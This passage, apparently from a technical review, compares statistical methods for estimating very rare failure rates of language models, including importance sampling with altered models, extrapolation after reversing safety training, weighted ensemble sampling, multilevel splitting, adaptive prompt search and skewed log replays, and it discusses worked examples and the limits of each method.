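Estimating $p(x)$ by repetition is slow when the model fails only once in a million attempts. Angell and colleagues speed this up by generating responses with an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. This is the same importance sampling that a developer can use on logs, applied to responses instead of turns. For $k$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to prompt $x$, the estimate is

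$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{g(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

where $p(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model would write that response, $g(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability for the altered copy, and $h$ is 1 if the grader labels the response a failure. If the copy was 1,000 times as likely to write a failing response, that failure counts as one thousandth. The estimate is unbiased as long as the copy can write every failing response that the original can. To keep the weights manageable, the researchers blend some of the original model's probabilities into the copy, which is a form of defensive mixing.

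They compared the results with 10,000 ordinary responses per prompt and found similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They left out prompts for which the 10,000 ordinary responses contained no failure, so the comparison provides little evidence about much lower probabilities. They had no direct check on their lowest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion.

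The method requires the model's weights and the probability of every generated response under both versions. A developer has these for its own models, but outside researchers can use the method only on open-weight models.

The main danger is that the altered copy may make one kind of failure common but leave another rare. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 5 in a million. The copy fails in the first way 10% of the time but in the second way only once in a million. A batch of 1,000 responses will usually contain about 100 failures of the first kind and none of the second, so the estimate will be about 5 in a million, half the true total. Nothing in the batch will look wrong. In about one batch in 1,000, the second kind of failure will appear once with a weight of 5, and the estimate will be about 500 times the true total. These rare overestimates make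 the estimate correct on average, even though it is too low in almost every batch.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. They point out that Angell's approach needs examples of the failure to build and tune the altered copy, which may be hard to obtain when the failure is rare. Their method uses a search signal that doesn't require such examples. On events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation needed to build the altered copy.

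They reached such low probabilities by choosing events whose true rates they could establish independently, such as the appearance of a particular word fragment, in models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. With 128 responses per estimate on the smaller model, GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of about 16. That is impressive for events this rare, but a harmful answer can take many more forms than a single word fragment.

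### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues use two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. The training made a failure rarer by changing the model's word probabilities. The researchers can reverse that change to a degree set by a parameter $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to $-1$ gives the safety-trained model, 0 gives the earlier one, and higher values give a model that fails more often.

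The "amplify" step uses this setting to make failures common enough to count. In the "locate" step, software generates ungraded responses at several settings and measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model. It uses these measurements to guess at which settings the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a straight line. If the setting is too low, there are few failures to study, and if it is too high, nearly every response fails and the line bends.

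In the "estimate" step, the researchers grade 1,024 new responses at the chosen setting $\alpha^*$. The share of failures gives the rate $\hat P_*$ there. They also need to know how quickly this rate falls as $\alpha$ decreases, and they can calculate that from the same batch. For each of the $m$ failing responses, the word probabilities show how much more or less likely the response would become if $\alpha$ changed slightly. The average gives the slope:

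$$\hat s_* = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,\text{failure}} \frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}\ln p_\alpha(y_i)\bigg|_{\alpha=\alpha^*}, \qquad \hat P(\beta) = \hat P_*\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\hat s_*}$$

The second formula extends the line to the model of interest, at setting $\beta$.

In the paper's main example, a batch at $\alpha^* = 4.5$ contained 124 failures, or 12.1% of the batch. The safety-trained model is 5.5 units away. With an invented slope of 1.6, its failure rate would be $0.121 \times e^{-8.8}$, or about 1 in 55,000. Over this distance, a true slope 10% lower would make the rate 2.4 times as high.

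Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on 41 failure rates that they had also measured directly, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rates. They estimate that the method works for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, 1,024 ordinary responses would have a 99% chance of containing no failures. The ungraded scan used roughly another 1,700 to 2,600 responses per case, which need computation but no grader.

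The batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate, which the researchers use as a cross-check. The table shows results for five of the tests, in which the model had to write a function without a security flaw. Coverage is the share of the original model's failing programs that also appeared in the amplified batch. An estimate of 1 would match the direct count.

| Direct failure rate | Coverage | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct count | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct count |
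|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 in 100,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

The first two rows are real cases of under-coverage. Reweighting gave a rate 77 times too low in one and, because of a single rare failure, 11 times too high in the other. Extrapolation was much more accurate in both. It takes the rate and slope at $\alpha^*$ from whatever failures the batch contains, so the batch doesn't have to include the original model's failing programs. Reweighting was more accurate when coverage was nearly complete.

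A developer couldn't use coverage to choose between the two estimates, because measuring it requires the direct count that the method is meant to avoid. A large gap between the estimates is a useful warning, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both estimates were far too low in the third row. The direct counts are also uncertain in the rarest cases, as the second row is based on only 5 failures and the third on 8.

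The method requires the full word probabilities of both versions. It also requires that safety training changed how often the failure occurs, because otherwise reversing that training won't make the failure common. All the tests used Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Since the method estimates the rate for a chosen prompt or set of prompts, a developer would still have to sample prompts to get a deployment rate.

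### Methods that leave the model unchanged

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than altered copies of it. They start many responses and pause at regular intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy responses in sparse groups that seem likely to fail and drop some from crowded groups that seem harmless, keeping each group's total weight the same.

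Suppose 1,000 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look more likely than the rest to fail. The software replaces those ten with 500 copies, dividing their total weight of 0.01 equally so that each copy has a weight of 0.00002. It then continues each copy with independent random sampling. If 20 copies fail, they add 0.0004 to the estimated failure probability. At that failure rate, the original ten responses would have produced 0.4 failures on average.

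This estimate is unbiased no matter how the software groups the responses, because every word still comes from the original model, but poor grouping makes it noisier. In a test with a very small story-writing model, the true rate of toxic stories was about 1 in 80,000, and each estimate used 14,336 responses. Compared with direct sampling, the best grouping was about twice as efficient and random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient. Even with the best grouping, the typical error of a single estimate was about 1.6 times the true rate.

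A twofold gain is small next to the figures for altered models, but those figures depend on the test. When Liu and colleagues ran Angell's method on the same task, its estimates varied more than those from direct sampling would have. This suggests that the published gain of 10 to 20 times may not carry over to every task, though a rival group's implementation on a tiny model isn't strong evidence against the method.

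Leaving the model unchanged also helps when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues generated responses for one toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same responses. The failure rate under this broader definition was 29 per 100,000. The estimate from weighted ensemble sampling with one of the better groupings was off by 1%. The estimate from Angell's method was 58% too low because its altered copy of the model had concentrated on the original, narrower set of failures.

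The simplest version needs a model that can continue a partial response and a grader that can score one. The best results came from also using the model's internal activations to group responses, since the first few words of an answer often don't show whether it will be harmful. If the grouping doesn't capture the early signs of some failure, the software may drop the responses that contain them. Most estimates will then miss that failure, but occasionally one of those responses will survive with a high weight and cause a large overestimate.

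Multilevel splitting works in a similar way but reaches the rare event through a series of score thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, the last of which defines the failure:

$$P(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

If $L_0$ is below every possible score and the chance of passing the threshold is 10% at each of six steps, the failure probability is one in a million. At each step, the sampler keeps the cases above the threshold and creates new variations on them. With 1,000 independent cases at every step, the relative standard error would be about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 19 million cases to match that.

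*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The rare event is a random input that makes a particular word fragment the model's top choice. The model always gives the same output for the same input, so the event is rare only because few inputs trigger it. In earlier work on this problem, importance sampling over text often failed to find any input that triggered the rarest outputs, so it estimated their probability as zero.

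Parulekar and Liu instead vary the model's internal activations, which, unlike text, can change gradually. This requires access to the activations and a statistical model of which activations ordinary inputs produce. If that statistical model is wrong, the estimate is biased no matter how many cases the sampler uses. The sampler may also miss a failure whose early stages don't raise the score, because it discards low-scoring cases at each step.

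Parulekar and Liu's method was more accurate than the strongest alternative on one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on a two-layer model. The alternative tended to overestimate, which they say may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks. Both methods are far from practical use on production models, which have many more layers and generate whole responses instead of one word fragment.

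### Searching for the prompts that fail

When a few prompts trigger a failure almost every time, the developer needs to sample those prompts more heavily. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* does this for mathematics questions whose names and numbers can be changed. The researchers generated about 100,000 versions of each question and found that failures were highly concentrated. On one question about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

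One method starts with random versions of a question and notes which ones the model gets wrong. It then makes the names and numbers in those versions more likely in the next round, and repeats this several times. The final estimate uses importance weights to correct for the skewed sampling, and some versions are still drawn uniformly to keep those weights bounded.

In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval. The gain was smaller in other cases and depended on how much of the error was random. The researchers counted a failure only when a majority vote of several answers was wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one question, the gain rose from about 4 times with four answers per vote to 16 times with sixteen. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the questions the model consistently gets wrong,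 which are the ones a search over prompts can find.

This method needs the least access, because it only requires sending chosen prompts and checking the answers. But sampling stays uniform until a round contains some failures. If the first failures are all of one kind, the method concentrates on that kind and may rarely sample the others. It also adjusts each name or number separately, so it may poorly represent failures that depend on an unusual combination of them.

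Despite the title, most of the measured failure rates were between 0.01% and 0.1%, ten to a hundred times the 0.001% that "five nines" would allow. The researchers excluded model and question combinations that had too few failures to study. The results therefore show that the method can greatly reduce the work needed to estimate a measurable rate, but not that it can find failures that ordinary sampling would never reveal.

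### A skewed replay with corrections

Williams and colleagues suggest that future replays could reach rarer failures by sampling some strata more heavily and correcting for the skew. A developer could also combine this with an altered model. If it draws $n$ of $N$ logged prefixes and generates $k$ responses to each, the combined estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1/N}{q_j}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_{jl}\mid x_j)}{g(y_{jl}\mid x_j)}\,h(y_{jl})\right]$$

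where $q_j$ is the probability of drawing prefix $x_j$ on a single draw. The part in brackets estimates the failure probability on one prefix, and the fraction in front corrects for how often the developer picked it. The estimate is unbiased if every prefix that could lead to a failure has some chance of selection and the altered model can write every failing response.

The potential gain is large. In the middle case of the first table, a log of 10 million prefixes contains 10,000 risky ones, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. Suppose a classifier flags 100,000 prefixes, including 9,000 of the risky ones, and the developer draws 5,000 prefixes from the flagged group and 5,000 from the rest. If the developer knew the failure probability on each prefix exactly, the relative standard error of the deployment rate would be about 15%, compared with 32% for 10,000 uniform draws. An ordinary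 replay with one response per prefix would need about 470 million responses to reach 15%.

The estimates for individual prefixes don't have to be precise. If each had a relative standard error of 50%, the overall error would rise only to about 16%, because independent errors average out. At 500 responses per prefix, the developer would generate and grade 5 million responses, roughly a hundredth as many as in an ordinary replay. The developer could reduce that number further by stopping early on prefixes that look safe, as Jones and colleagues propose for their own method.

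The evidence for these methods comes from different settings. Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day on real content, but it measures existing posts rather than newly generated responses. OpenAI has compared uniform replays with later production traffic. Angell and colleagues tested altered-model sampling on benchmark questions and left estimates over real users' prompts to future work. None of these results shows how the errors would interact if a developer used all the methods on one set of logs.

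Long responses are likely to be a serious problem because a response's weight is a product over all its word fragments, so small differences compound. If the altered model's probability is 1% too high for each of 1,000 fragments, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. Angell and colleagues give formulas for models that reason before answering and for conversations with several turns, but they tested only single answers without reasoning. A coding agent's session can be far longer, and the developer would also have to simulate the results of any tool calls.

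No sampling method removes grading errors. For a failure that happens once in 10 million turns, even one false positive in a million would dominate the estimate. People would need to check the flagged responses with the largest weights before the developer relied on the result.

A developer could test the combined method on a failure common enough for a large uniform replay to count, such as self-harm failures, which occur at 3.7 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.4. If a skewed replay with a small fraction of the graded responses repeatedly gave the same rate as a uniform replay in the same environment, the corrections would be working for that failure. The developer should then repeat the test, leaving one known form of the failure out when building both the classifier and the altered model, to see how far the estimate falls.
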